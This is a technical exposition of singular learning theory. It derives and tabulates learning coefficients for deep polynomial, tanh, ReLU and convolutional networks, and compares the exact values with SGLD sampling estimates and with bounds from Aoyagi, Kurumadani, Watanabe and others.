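A closer comparison keeps the form of W but gives each layer its own pair θ₁, θ₂. The sum of the squared entries of a 2-by-2 matrix is at least twice the absolute value of its determinant, and the determinant of a product is the product of the determinants. K is therefore at least a constant times the product of the layers' |det W|. Because the layers use separate weights, the rule for products implies that λ can't be lower than the threshold of a single |det W|. Here det W = (θ₁ + θ₂)θ₂² − θ₁⁴, and its Newton polygon gives a threshold of 5/8. With separate pairs, λ is therefore at least 5/8 at every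 depth. Repeating one pair adds no weights as depth grows, yet λ is already down to 3/8 at depth 2.

With q ≥ 2, λ falls towards zero as the depth L grows, even if each layer has its own pair of weights. The later activations raise the first layer's weights to the power q^(L−1), so λ is at most 3/(4q^(L−1)). For q = 2 and L = 5, this bound is 3/64, compared with 3/124 for repeated weights, so most of the fall from 3/4 would happen without repetition.

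### Comparison with sampling

Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues also estimated each λ with the SGLD sampler of Lau and colleagues, and all the estimates were too low. For every network, they ran five chains of 10,000 steps with a step size of 0.00001 and γ = 1.

| Depth L | λ, exact (q = 2) | λ, estimated (q = 2) | Error, q = 2 | Error, q = 3 | Error, q = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.750 | 0.677 | 9.7% | 9.7% | 9.7% |
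| 2 | 0.250 | 0.154 | 38.4% | 56.8% | 38.0% |
| 3 | 0.107 | 0.038 | 64.5% | 56.7% | 46.8% |
| 4 | 0.050 | 0.014 | 72.0% | 62.7% | no estimate |
| 5 | 0.024 | 0.006 | 75.2% | no estimate | no estimate |

In the three cases without an estimate, the sampler became numerically unstable.

The chains were probably too short for this step size. At each step, SGLD adds noise with variance equal to the step size. Over 10,000 steps, the noise alone moves each weight by about 0.3. At θ₁ = θ₂ = 0.3 and with both inputs equal to 1, the larger output of the depth-5 network with q = 2 is only about 0.0000014. A chain that starts at the origin therefore spends most of its time where the loss is practically zero, so the average excess loss is too small. Lau and colleagues recommend lengthening the chain until the loss stops rising and discarding the steps before that point.

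Even a perfect sampler might not give an estimate of 3/124 at depth 5. The loss gap grows like the 62nd power of the entries of W, so at ordinary values of n the posterior spreads until some entries are close to 1. When entries are that large, the γ term also limits how far the weights spread, and the rule for small ε may not be accurate.

The experiment shows that one reasonable-looking choice of settings can give an estimate four times too small without any warning. Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues didn't adjust the settings to each network, so the experiment doesn't show that SGLD would fail after tuning. The origin is also difficult to sample, like the most degenerate settings of linear networks in *From Global to Local*.

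For q = 2, the exact method took 0.05 seconds at depth 1 and 220 seconds at depth 5, while sampling took 461 and 581 seconds. For q = 3 at depth 4, the exact method was slower, at 1,173 seconds against 495, mostly because expanding the polynomial took so long. The two methods ran on different hardware, so the comparison is only rough.

The estimates are more accurate about the order of the learning coefficients than about their values, and many applications need only the order. For each q, the estimates fall with depth, as the exact values do. Among the ten different networks with an estimate, 42 of the 45 pairs are in the correct order. All three errors involve networks with different powers. For example, at depth 2 the exact value is higher for q = 3 than for q = 4, but the estimate is 0.081 for q = 3 and 0.093 for q = 4.

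## Networks with one hidden layer of tanh units

The networks so far computed polynomials in their inputs. A network with H tanh units, one input, one output and no biases computes

f(x) = a₁ tanh(b₁x) + … + a_H tanh(b_Hx)

A network with H tanh units in its hidden layer has 2H weights, because each unit has an input weight b_i and an output weight a_i. When the input weights are small, tanh is almost linear and the units nearly duplicate one another. The learning coefficient λ depends on how far the curvature of tanh makes the units distinguishable in the data.

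### From tanh to sums of powers

The power series of tanh contains only odd powers:

tanh(u) = u − u³/3 + 2u⁵/15 − …

Substituting u = b_i x for each unit and collecting the powers of x gives, up to constant factors, the coefficients

S₁ = a₁b₁ + … + a_Hb_H
S₃ = a₁b₁³ + … + a_Hb_H³
S₅ = a₁b₁⁵ + … + a_Hb_H⁵

and so on. The network computes the zero function exactly when all these sums are zero, and near such weights K behaves like S₁² + S₃² + S₅² + …

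Only the first H sums matter. With two units, for example,

S₅ = (b₁² + b₂²)S₃ − b₁²b₂²S₁

so S₅ is small whenever S₁ and S₃ are. The same relation between powers makes every later sum small too. With linear hidden units, only S₁ appears.

The powers b_i, b_i³, b_i⁵, … form a table with one row per unit, a variant of what algebra calls a Vandermonde matrix. Aoyagi therefore speaks of Vandermonde matrix type singularities, and finds the same type in mixtures of normal distributions. Two numbers describe each case: the first exponent and the step between exponents. For tanh they are 1 and 2, which Aoyagi writes as m = 1 and Q = 2. (This m is not the multiplicity.)

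### The zero function

Aoyagi (2019), in *Learning Coefficient of Vandermonde Matrix-Type Singularities in Model Selection*, gives the exact λ for one input. For one output and tanh units, the formula at the zero function becomes

λ = (k² + k + H)/(4k + 2), where k is the whole part of √H

The multiplicity is 2 when H is a perfect square and 1 otherwise.

| Hidden units H | λ, linear units | λ, tanh units | Half the codimension | Half the number of weights |
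|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 1/2 | 5/6 | 3/2 | 3 |
| 4 | 1/2 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 9 | 1/2 | 3/2 | 9/2 | 9 |
| 100 | 1/2 | 5 | 50 | 100 |

When the number of hidden units H is a perfect square, λ is √H/2. Between consecutive perfect squares, λ increases linearly with H. Going from 99 to 100 units adds two weights but raises λ by only 1/38.

With linear units, the two-layer formula gives λ = 1/2 at every width. Each extra tanh unit enlarges the set of functions around zero, and λ rises, but far more slowly than the codimension of the fibre, which is H. In deep linear networks λ is half the codimension, but this fails for tanh as soon as there are two units.

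The case H = 2 shows where the value 2/3 comes from. Let δ = √ε, as before, and suppose that both input weights have size about t. Weights this small have a prior probability of about t². For S₁ to be below δ, one combination of the output weights must be below δ/t. For S₃ to be below δ, another combination must be below δ/t³, which is no restriction once t³ < δ. The volume of good weights at this size is therefore about

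t² · (δ/t) · min(1, δ/t³)

When the input weights have size t above δ^(1/3), the volume is δ²/t², which grows as t shrinks. Below δ^(1/3), the cubic terms are negligible and the volume is δt, which falls as t shrinks because smaller input weights take up less of parameter space. The volume is therefore largest at t = δ^(1/3), where it is δ^(4/3), so λ = 2/3.

With four units, every size between δ^(1/3) and δ^(1/5) gives a volume of about δ². Adding these volumes gives the factor log(1/δ) that corresponds to m = 2.

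The local coefficient is smallest where all the weights are zero. This follows from Aoyagi's theorem that, for a sum of squares of functions that are each homogeneous in some group of weights, the local coefficient is smallest where the whole group is zero. Homogeneous means that scaling the group by a factor multiplies the function by a fixed power of that factor. At a typical point of the fibre, the output weights are zero and the input weights are all different. K then has a nondegenerate quadratic minimum in the output weights, and the local coefficient is H/2. For 100 units, the local coefficient ranges from 5 where all the weights are zero to 50 at a typical point.

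For wide networks, the asymptotic value is accurate only with an enormous amount of data. With 100 units, the best size for the input weights at tolerance ε is between ε^(1/38) and ε^(1/42). At ε = 10⁻⁶ that is still about 0.7, so the weights have barely shrunk.

### Freezing the input weights

A second architecture uses the same units but draws the input weights at random and never trains them. It has half as many trainable weights, yet its λ is higher. *A Statistical Difference between Single-Layer Learning and Hierarchical Learning* (Watanabe, 2026) compares the two. With fixed input weights, the network is linear in its remaining weights, so it is a regular model. For one input and one output, its λ is H/2, which is also the value at a typical point of the first architecture's fibre. With 100 units, training the input weights as well lowers λ from 50 to 5.

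For any true function and any n, the expected free energy of the trained network is at most the average for the frozen networks. The probability of the data under the trained network is the average, over random input weights, of its probability under the frozen networks. Free energy is minus the log of this probability, and minus the log of an average is at most the average of minus the logs.

The gap between 50 and 5 overstates how much the two networks differ at ordinary sample sizes. Watanabe's formula for the frozen network's error adds a term nν/(nν + 1) for each hidden unit, where the numbers ν measure how distinct the units' outputs are on the inputs. Each term is close to 1 only when its ν is well above 1/n. The functions tanh(b_i x) for 100 random values of b_i are very similar on a short interval, so most of the ν are tiny, and the frozen network also behaves as if it had only a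 few weights until n is very large.

### A rule for counting

Kurumadani (2026), in *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks*, gives a bound on λ for a wide class of activations and explains it as a shopping problem. Call a hidden unit spare if the true function doesn't need it. For one input and one output, the rule is:

- The budget is the number of input weights on the spare units.
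- The items have prices equal to the orders of the activation's nonzero derivatives at zero, with one item at each price.
- The shopper buys the cheapest items first and may buy a fraction of the last one. The number of items can't exceed the number of output weights on the spare units.

Then 2λ is at most the number of weights on the units that the true function needs plus the number of items bought.

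For the zero function all H units are spare, so the budget is H. The odd derivatives of tanh at zero are nonzero and the even ones vanish, so the prices are 1, 3, 5 and so on. The first k items cost 1 + 3 + … + (2k − 1) = k². A budget of H therefore buys k whole items, where k is the whole part of √H, and the remaining H − k² buys a fraction of the next item, which costs 2k + 1. This gives

2λ = k + (H − k²)/(2k + 1)

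which is the exact formula again. With H = 3, the shopper buys the first item for 1 and two thirds of the second for 2, so 2λ = 5/3.

The rule comes from the same balance as the calculation for two units. Each item stands for one of the sums that must be small, and its degree p is the power of the input weights in that sum. If the input weights have size δ^τ, they contribute Hτ to the exponent of the volume. Each sum contributes 1 − pτ, or nothing once pτ exceeds 1. The exponent is the minimum of this total over τ. By the duality theorem of linear programming, it equals the largest number of items, counting fractions, whose degrees add up to at most H.

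The calculation covers only input weights for which the required sums are independent equations in the output weights. Other regions of weight space could hold more volume, so in general the rule gives only an upper bound on λ. Kurumadani proves that the rule is exact if the equations are independent for every nonzero choice of input weights. This condition fails for two or more tanh units, because two units with the same input weight give identical columns of coefficients. Aoyagi proves separately that such coincidences don't lower λ when the network has one input.

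### Changing the activation

An activation that is flatter at zero gives the zero function a smaller learning coefficient λ, just as a higher power did for a single slope.

The activation x^p has only one nonzero derivative at zero, of order p, so the rule has one term. H units cover the fraction H/p of that term, up to a maximum of 1, and λ is half this fraction. It therefore equals H/(2p) when H < p and 1/2 when H ≥ p. The rule is exact here because the only equation, a₁b₁^p + … + a_Hb_H^p = 0, restricts the output weights whenever some input weight is nonzero. For one unit it gives 1/(2p), the value Graziani found.

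The activation x + x³ has two terms, which require one and three hidden units under the rule. Up to four units, the rule therefore gives the same values as for tanh. No term remains for a fifth unit, so the bound stays at 1, half the number of coefficients that the network can vary. Every polynomial activation has such an upper limit on λ, while for tanh λ grows without limit as units are added.

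The swish activation, x/(1 + e^(−x)), has nonzero derivatives at x = 0 of orders 1, 2, 4, 6, 8 and so on. The table gives the rule's values for the zero function with one input and one output.

| Activation | Prices | H = 1 | H = 2 | H = 4 | H = 9 | H = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x³ | 3 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| x + x³ | 1, 3 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| tanh x | 1, 3, 5, … | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1 | 3/2 | 5 |
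| swish | 1, 2, 4, 6, … | 1/2 | 3/4 | 9/8 | 5/3 | 5.23 |
| e^x − 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4, … | 1/2 | 3/4 | 7/6 | 15/8 | 6.82 |

The values for x³, tanh and e^x − 1 are exact. Aoyagi's theorem covers tanh and e^x − 1 because the exponents in their Taylor series rise in equal steps. The exponents for swish don't, so the theorem doesn't apply directly, and the swish values are in general only upper bounds. They are exact for one or two units, because only the first two sums matter there and these are the same as for e^x − 1. The first two values for x + x³ are exact by the same comparison with tanh.

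The functions sin x and arctan x have the same vanishing derivatives at 0 as tanh x, so they give the same λ at the zero function. λ depends only on which derivatives vanish. The sizes of the nonzero derivatives affect the bounded part of the free energy.

### The function tanh(x) in wider networks

A network with one tanh unit computes tanh(x) when a = b = 1, or when a = b = −1, since tanh is odd. Near either setting it is a regular model with two weights, so λ = 1. A network with more units can compute the same function, and its λ depends on what the spare units do.

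A single spare unit has two main possibilities. The first is that it is switched off, with both of its weights, a and b, near zero. Its contribution is then roughly abx, so K behaves like u² + v² + (ab)², where u and v are the errors in the two weights of the true unit. The rule for sums gives λ = 1/2 + 1/2 + 1/2 = 3/2.

Or it can copy the true unit, with an input weight 1 + c for some small c. Its contribution is then

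a tanh((1 + c)x) = a tanh(x) + ac · x tanh′(x) + ½ac² · x² tanh″(x) + …

The true unit can cancel the first term by changing its output weight and the second by changing its input weight. The first remaining error has size ac², so K behaves like u² + v² + (ac²)², where u and v now measure the combined errors that the true unit can cancel. This gives λ = 1/2 + 1/2 + 1/4 = 5/4. The copy has the lower value, so λ = 5/4 for two units.

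For more spare units, Kurumadani applies the counting rule both where the spare units are switched off and where they copy the true unit. The true unit's two weights contribute 2 to 2λ, and the rule gives the rest from the number of spare units. For switched-off units, the error terms have the usual orders 1, 3, 5, …, because the derivatives are taken at zero. For copies, the orders are 2, 3, 4, …. Order 1 is missing because the true unit can cancel that error, and even orders appear because tanh is not odd around any point other than zero.

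| Units H | Spare units | λ with all spares copied | λ with all spares switched off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 5/4 | 3/2 |
| 3 | 2 | 3/2 | 5/3 |
| 4 | 3 | 5/3 | 11/6 |
| 9 | 8 | 19/8 | 12/5 |
| 10 | 9 | 5/2 | 5/2 |
| 11 | 10 | 13/5 | 18/7 |

λ for the function is the smaller entry in each row. Copies have the lower value for up to eight spare units. With nine, the two values are equal because both cases give three items, with copies using 2 + 3 + 4 units and switched-off units using 1 + 3 + 5. From ten onwards, switched-off units have the lower value, because the number of spare units needed for each new item rises by 2 at each step, compared with only 1 for copies.

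Aoyagi's 2008 theorem for one input confirms these values and covers every other arrangement. Suppose that H₁ units, including the true one, sit at the true input weight or its negative, and that H₀ units sit near zero. With one output, the local coefficient at the lowest point of this kind is

1/2 + (k² + k + 2H₁)/(4(k + 1)) + (j² + j + H₀)/(4j + 2)

where k is the largest whole number with k² + k ≤ 2H₁ and j is the whole part of √H₀. For four units that all sit at the true input weight, k = 2 and the formula gives 1/2 + 14/12 = 5/3. If three of them are switched off instead, it gives 1/2 + 1/2 + 5/6 = 11/6.

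The terms for the two places add. Splitting the spare units between them spends some of the budget on the items that require the least of it in each place, so the total number of items is never below what the better place alone would give. Spare units can also sit at some third input weight, such as b = 2, with output weights that cancel. The first such unit adds 1/2 to λ, as a single switched-off unit does, and further units there add at least as much as further switched-off ones. So neither arrangement lowers λ below the smaller entry in the table.

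The same values hold for any function a·tanh(bx) with a and b nonzero. They are higher than those for the zero function at every width. With four units, for example, λ is 5/3 for tanh(x) and 1 for the zero function.

The best placement of the spare units depends on the activation. For swish, Kurumadani's bounds are better for copies than for units at zero with up to 16 spare units, and the two tie at 17. For e^x − 1, copies are always better, because the terms at zero are 1, 2, 3, … and copying removes the smallest without adding any.

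### Several inputs

With M inputs and N outputs, each hidden unit has M input weights and N output weights. A term of degree p in the series now has one coefficient for each output and each product of p inputs, with repeats allowed, so there are several coefficients to count at each degree. For the zero function, the degrees of the counted coefficients can add up to at most HM, and at most HN coefficients can be counted.

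With two inputs, two outputs and two units, there are four items that each count 1 toward the limit of 4, so all four fit and the rule gives λ ≤ 2. The exact value is 5/3. It follows from a theorem by Aoyagi that covers the zero function with up to four hidden units and any number of inputs and outputs.

The rule misses the best region because it assumes that the units' input weights point in independent directions. Two units with nearly parallel input weights together respond to only one combination of the inputs, which leaves fewer linear errors to remove. Low-rank matrices lowered λ for two-layer linear networks in the same way.

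The linear values lead to a better bound for tanh. Make all the input weights of size δ^(1/3), so that the cubic terms are already of order δ. This multiplies the volume by δ^(HM/3). The linear terms still have to be below δ. After rescaling the input weights to ordinary size, this is the linear problem at tolerance δ^(2/3), with a volume of (δ^(2/3)) raised to twice the linear λ. So

λ for tanh ≤ HM/6 + ⅔ · (λ for linear units)

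With two inputs, two outputs and two hidden units, the linear value is 3/2 and the bound is 4/6 + 1 = 5/3, which is exact. The linear value is also a lower bound, because the linear errors are part of the tanh network's loss gap. The table gives the zero function's λ for networks with equal numbers of inputs, outputs and hidden units.

| Inputs, outputs and units | Linear units, exact | Tanh units, exact | Tanh units, counting rule |
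|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 3/2 | 5/3 | 2 |
| 3 | 7/2 | 23/6 | 9/2 |
| 4 | 6 | 20/3 | 8 |

The rule is also too high for linear units. Kurumadani points out that it gives d²/2 when all three sizes are d, while the exact value is about 3d²/8. The rule agrees with the exact value in reduced-rank regression when the best matrices have the lowest or highest possible rank.

Aoyagi (2010), in *Log canonical threshold and singularities in learning theory*, derived earlier bounds that do take parallel input weights into account, for any number of units, and conjectured that they were exact. They are exact for two inputs, outputs and units, where they give 5/3, and for three of each, where they give 23/6. But for four of each they give 7, and the exact value, found later, is 20/3, so the conjecture is false. The lower value comes from input weights that lie close to a plane, whereas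 the 2010 bound compares weights close to a line with other arrangements.

No exact formula covers more than four units with several inputs, even at the zero function. For very wide networks, Watanabe proves that λ grows at most like H^(M/(M+1)) · N^(1/(M+1)), up to a factor that depends only on M. With frozen input weights, λ is HN/2, so training the input weights gives a smaller λ once H is large enough. This reduction shrinks as the number of inputs M grows, because the exponent M/(M + 1) approaches 1. With one output and many inputs, the bound can exceed the frozen network's λ, in which case it doesn't show any reduction.

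Watanabe illustrates the result with 100 inputs, 100 outputs and 10,000 hidden units. The frozen network has λ = 500,000, and the formula gives a bound of about 13,737 for the trained one. But these sizes are far from the limit in which the formula holds. With 100 inputs there are 171,700 cubic terms for each output, many more than the 10,000 hidden units, so the higher-order terms that the formula relies on are not involved.

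The counting rule applies without this limit. Of the total of 1,000,000, the 10,000 items that count 1 each use up 10,000, and the rest covers 330,000 items that count 3 each. That makes 340,000 items, so λ ≤ 340,000/2 = 170,000, which is about a third of the frozen network's value and a sixth of half the number of weights. The exact value could be much lower, since the best lower bound from the linear terms is 5,000.

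## Networks with ReLU units

A ReLU unit outputs max(0, u), where u is its weighted input. When u is negative, the output is zero and the unit is off. With one input, one output and H hidden units with biases, the network computes

f(x) = a₁ max(0, b₁x + c₁) + … + a_H max(0, b_Hx + c_H)

Suppose the inputs range from −1 to 1. If c_i is below −|b_i|, unit i is off for every input, and it stays off when its three weights change slightly. When all the units are off, the network computes the zero function. The fibre of the zero function therefore has positive volume, whereas with linear or tanh units it has zero volume.

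### The zero function

*A Sober Look at Neural Network Initializations* (2019) distinguishes three states of a ReLU unit on a bounded input range. An inactive unit is off for every input, and a fully active unit is on for every input. A semi-active unit switches between off and on inside the range, at the kink x = −c/b. If b and c are uniform between −1 and 1, a unit is inactive with probability 1/4, fully active with probability 1/4 and semi-active with probability 1/2.

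All H units are inactive with probability 4^(−H), and V(ε) never falls below this value. V(ε) therefore tends to a positive constant as ε shrinks, so λ = 0 at every width. The table compares this with the values of λ for the same function in the earlier architectures.

| Hidden units | H = 1 | H = 4 | H = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, no biases | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Tanh, no biases | 1/2 | 1 | 5 |
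| ReLU, no biases | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| ReLU with biases | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Adding biases to tanh units can't reduce λ to zero, because their loss gap K is analytic, and an analytic function that is zero on an open region is zero everywhere. For ReLU units, only the volume definition gives λ = 0. The region where all units are off contributes nothing to the zeta function, because K^z is zero throughout it.

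The free energy confirms the value. *Bayesian Free Energy of Deep ReLU Neural Network in Overparametrized Cases* (Nagayasu and Watanabe, 2023) gives the expected free energy as nS plus a Kullback-Leibler divergence, where S is the entropy of the true distribution. The divergence can't be negative, and the region where all units are off keeps it below H log 4 for H units, or about 1.39 per unit. The penalty for the zero function therefore stays bounded as n grows, but it may not be small, since the bound for 100 units is 139.

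### Units without biases

Without biases, every kink is at x = 0. Let P₊ be the sum of a_ib_i over the units with positive b_i, and P₋ the sum of a_i|b_i| over those with negative b_i. The network computes P₊x for positive x and P₋|x| for negative x. If the inputs take both signs, K behaves like the squared error in P₊ plus the squared error in P₋.

For the zero function, both sums must be zero. If all the input weights have the same sign, one sum is empty, which leaves one equation, and the local coefficient is 1/2. If the signs are mixed, there are two equations in separate weights, and the local coefficient is 1 at a typical setting of the weights. So λ is 1/2 at every width. The multiplicity is 2 for a single unit, where K is proportional to (ab)², and 1 for wider networks.

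The function max(0, x) also has λ = 1/2 at every width. When all the input weights are positive, P₋ is empty and P₊ = 1 is the only equation. The line y = x is more complex for this architecture, with λ = 1, because it requires both P₊ = 1 and P₋ = −1 and therefore needs units of both signs. A single linear unit computes the same line with λ = 1/2.

The zero function gets its low λ from settings in which all the input weights have the same sign, and these are rare in a wide network. Their probability is 2^(1−H), which is 1/512 for ten units. Ignoring constant factors, settings with mixed signs hold most of the prior mass near the zero function until n reaches about 4^(H−1), or 260,000 for ten units. The free energy grows roughly as log n up to that point and as ½ log n after it.

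### One kink inside the input range

With biases, a single unit a·ReLU(bx + c) can compute a function that is zero up to some point t inside the input range and a straight line of nonzero slope beyond it. Multiplying b and c by a positive number and dividing a by the same number leaves the function unchanged, so the function depends on the three weights only through two numbers, the slope and the position of the kink. K has a nondegenerate minimum in these two numbers, so λ = 2/2 = 1.

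In a wider network, the spare units can all be off, which multiplies V(ε) by a constant and leaves the exponent at 1. One setting gives only an upper bound on λ, as *Learning Coefficients in Semi-Regular Models* (2024) points out, so we must rule out lower values elsewhere on the fibre. At every setting that computes the function, some unit with a nonzero output weight is on over a short interval to the right of t. If we hold all the other weights fixed, this unit's b and c must each lie within about √ε of particular values, which leaves an area of order ε. So V(ε) is at most of order ε, and λ is exactly 1 at every width. For tanh(x), by contrast, the first spare unit raises λ from 1 to 5/4.

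Counting the numbers that determine the function also works for larger networks, as long as the count is constant near the setting. Grigsby, Lindsey and colleagues (2022), in *Functional dimension of feedforward ReLU neural networks*, call this count the functional dimension. Their first example is a network with one input, two hidden ReLU units and a ReLU at the output, with seven weights including biases. At one group of settings, the function has two kinks, two slopes and a constant level, so the functional dimension is 5. At another group, the output ReLU cuts off the first hidden unit's entire contribution, so the function has one kink and one slope, and the dimension is 2. The local learning coefficients are half these dimensions, 5/2 and 1.

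Rescaling alone keeps the functional dimension below the number of weights in any network with a hidden layer. Grigsby and colleagues also construct fibres, or sets of weight settings that compute the same function, on which the functional dimension varies. Settings in such a fibre can differ in how many independent changes to the function they allow. Earlier work that they cite found that in tanh networks without redundant units, the function determines the weights up to reordering the units and flipping signs, which leaves much less freedom than in ReLU networks.

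### Treating each group of units as a linear network

Kurumadani's counting rule for tanh networks requires an analytic activation, so it doesn't apply to ReLU. Aoyagi's 2025 paper instead uses the fact that a ReLU network is linear on any set of inputs for which the same units are on.

The method starts from one setting of the weights and divides the inputs into regions according to which units are on. It removes the units that are off for every input. Each group of units that are on for the same inputs acts as a linear network with one hidden layer, with the biases treated as weights on an extra input that is always 1. According to the theorem, the network's λ is the sum of the λ values that the two-layer linear formula gives for each group, and the multiplicities combine as in the rule for sums.

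For example, take the function that equals 2 + x for negative x and 2 + 2x for positive x, with inputs between −1 and 1. In a network with three units, let unit 1 compute x + 2, so it is always on, and let unit 2 compute max(0, x). Unit 3 has the weighted input −x − 2, so it is always off and the method removes it. The weights may range up to 3 in size, so this setting is in the interior of the allowed range.

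For negative x, only unit 1 is on, so the error there is a line whose two coefficients are the errors in a₁b₁ and a₁c₁. For positive x, the error is the sum of the lines from units 1 and 2. Subtracting the line for negative x from the line for positive x leaves only the error from unit 2. K therefore behaves like the squared errors of unit 1 plus those of unit 2, so the two groups can be analyzed separately.

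Each group is a linear network with two inputs, one hidden unit and one output, and its map has rank 1. The linear formula gives (2 + 1 − 1)/2 = 1 for each group, so the theorem gives λ = 2.

A direct calculation gives the same value. The function consists of two lines that meet at the kink, and two numbers determine each line. Small changes to the weights can move all four numbers independently, so λ is 4/2 = 2. Moving the kink also changes which region some inputs lie in, but this has little effect on K. If the kink moves by a small distance τ, the line to its right shifts by an amount proportional to τ, which adds about τ² to K. The inputs that change region form a strip of width τ, where the error is about τ, so they add only about τ³.

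### When units share a kink

We can no longer ignore this strip when two units have their kinks in the same place. For example, a network with two units and biases can represent max(0, x) with both kinks at zero and each unit supplying half of the slope. Both units are on for the same inputs, so they form one group. The linear formula for two inputs, two hidden units, one output and rank 1 gives λ = 1.

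Now move one kink to −g/2 and the other to g/2. To the right of both kinks, the function remains exactly x. To the left of both, it remains zero. Between them, the error is a triangle with base g and height g/4, and its square integrates to g³/48. If u and v are the errors in the slope and height of the line to the right of the kinks, then K behaves like

u² + v² + |g|³

The condition |g|³ < ε allows |g| up to ε^(1/3), so the gap between the kinks contributes 1/3. The local coefficient is 1/2 + 1/2 + 1/3 = 4/3 by the rule for sums, so the theorem's value of 1 is too low.

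An analytic K can't produce such a term, because a nonnegative analytic function of one variable starts with an even power. A single separate direction can therefore contribute 1/2, 1/4 or 1/6, but never 1/3, although two directions that contribute 1/6 each add up to 1/3. The odd power here comes from a region of inputs whose width depends on the weights.

Aoyagi's proof sums K over the regions with positive volume and assumes these regions stay fixed near the chosen setting. When two kinks coincide at that setting, the strip between them has no width there, so the sum leaves it out. The proof also relies on Hironaka's theorem, which requires K to be analytic. Aoyagi's theorem gives the correct learning coefficient when each kink inside the input range belongs to a single unit, as in the example with two lines, or when the regions can't move, as with one input and no biases. It can give the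 wrong value when several units share a movable kink.

For max(0, x) with biases, this error doesn't affect the function's λ, because the second unit can be off and the smallest local value is 1 anyway. The error does matter without biases and with two inputs. Suppose the inputs fill a disc around the origin and the true function is max(0, x₁). Each unit switches along a line through the origin, so a unit can be off for the whole disc only if both its input weights are zero.

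With a single unit, λ is 1. A second unit adds 1/2 if its output weight is zero, but only 1/3 if it copies the direction of the first. In the second case, if the angle between the two switching lines is g, the error is about g in a wedge of width about g, so K again contains a term |g|³. The function's λ is therefore 4/3, while grouping the two units as a linear network gives 1. Aoyagi states the theorem for units with biases, so this example tests the method in a related case and doesn't contradict the theorem.

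Other results that assume an analytic K also may not hold for ReLU networks. *Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models* proves, for an analytic loss, that the rank of the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives of the loss) at any local minimum is at most twice the local learning coefficient. The inequality does hold at the setting where two units share a kink, since the rank is 2 and twice the coefficient is 8/3.

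The paper also tests the inequality on three-input networks, using sampled estimates of λ at five settings that compute the zero function. With GELU, a smooth activation similar to ReLU, twice the estimated λ was roughly an upper bound on the number of large eigenvalues. With ReLU, the results didn't clearly support the inequality.

The choice of settings may explain part of this. At four of the five settings, some units in the last hidden layer have input weights that are all zero. When such a unit's input weights move slightly away from zero, the direction of the move determines which inputs turn the unit on. The curvature of K then varies with direction in a way that no single Hessian can describe.

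### Deep networks with more units and layers than needed

Depth makes it easier for ReLU units to be off. The first hidden layer outputs only nonnegative numbers, so a unit in the second layer with only negative weights is off for every input, even without a bias. *Probabilistic bounds on neuron death in deep rectifier networks* (2020) calls a layer dead if all its units are off for every input, and notes that one dead layer makes the whole network dead. With two or more hidden layers, the zero function therefore has λ = 0 even without biases, whereas it has λ = 1/2 with one hidden layer and no biases.

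For other functions, Nagayasu and Watanabe bound the free energy from above. They assume that a ReLU network with biases generated the data, with Gaussian noise, and that the learner's network has at least as many layers. Each of its layers must be at least as wide as the corresponding true layer, and any extra layers must be at least as wide as the last true hidden layer. If the inputs are bounded or nonnegative, then

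expected free energy ≤ nS + (d*/2) log n + C

where d* is the number of weights and biases in the true network. The coefficient of log n doesn't depend on the size of the learner's network.

The proof finds a large enough set of weights with K below a constant multiple of 1/n. Four kinds of weights make up this set:

- **Weights that copy the true network** must be within about 1/√n of their target values. Each of them multiplies the volume by about n^(−1/2), which adds ½ log n to the free energy.
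- **Weights into spare units** can take any negative values in a fixed range, as can the biases of these units, so the spare units are off.
- **Weights out of spare units** can take any values in a fixed range, because they multiply zero.
- **Weights of extra layers** form a matrix close to the identity, with small positive deviations and positive biases. Every unit that carries the signal is then on, so the layer acts as an invertible linear map. The output layer undoes this map and subtracts the biases.

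Only the d* weights that copy the true network have to be set more precisely as n grows, so the volume of the set is at least a constant times n^(−d*/2). This argument uses only an upper bound on K, so K doesn't have to be analytic. Invertible layers dropped out of the calculation for linear networks for a similar reason.

Extra width and depth raise the constant C in the bound but not the coefficient of log n. With a uniform prior between −1 and 1, each spare weight that must be negative adds log 2, or about 0.69, to C. At n = 1,000,000, a weight that must match the true network adds about 6.9 to the bound, about as much as ten of these spare weights.

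The bound is also too high in simple cases because it doesn't account for rescaling. Suppose the true network has one input, one hidden unit and one output. It has four weights, including the two biases, so the bound on λ is 2. But three numbers determine the function (the slope, the position of the kink and the output bias), so λ is at most 3/2. In general, accounting for rescaling lowers the bound by another 1/2 for each hidden unit in the true network.

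If the inputs are unbounded and take both signs, a first-layer hidden unit with nonzero input weights can't be off for all inputs. Nagayasu and Watanabe then require the weights out of the spare first-layer units to be within 1/√n of zero. This adds 1/2 to the bound on λ for each pair of a spare first-layer unit and a true second-layer unit.

For Gaussian inputs, a direct calculation shows that this extra term is unnecessary. A spare unit with a negative bias has almost no effect if inputs rarely reach its kink. To keep K below ε with one input, the kink must be at a distance of about √(2 log 1/ε), so the input weight must be smaller than the bias by that factor. The volume of such weights shrinks like (log 1/ε)^(−1/2), which is slower than any power of ε. The spare unit therefore adds nothing to λ and only about ½ log log n to the free energy.

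The volume rule gives λ = 0 and m = 1/2 for the zero function in a network with one ReLU unit, but in the standard theory m is always a whole number.

### Convolutional networks and skip connections

The argument for extra layers holds only if later layers can undo them, which is harder in a convolutional network because it applies the same small filter at every position of an image. Nagayasu and Watanabe (2023), in *Free energy of Bayesian Convolutional Neural Network with Skip Connection*, study networks whose convolutional layers use 3-by-3 filters and ReLU units. These networks then average over positions and classify the image with fully connected layers.

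Spare convolutional layers increase the bound on λ, although spare filters don't. If the last convolutional layer of the true network has H filters, each extra layer adds (9H + 1)H/2 to the bound. The extra layer has to pass on H images, and a later 3-by-3 filter generally can't undo blur from an earlier one. All the weights and biases that carry these images must therefore be within about 1/√n of the values that copy the images exactly.

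With skip connections, the bound is again half the number of weights in the true network, whatever the depth. This is possible because, in an extra block with several layers, the inner layers can be off while the skip connection carries the images past them.

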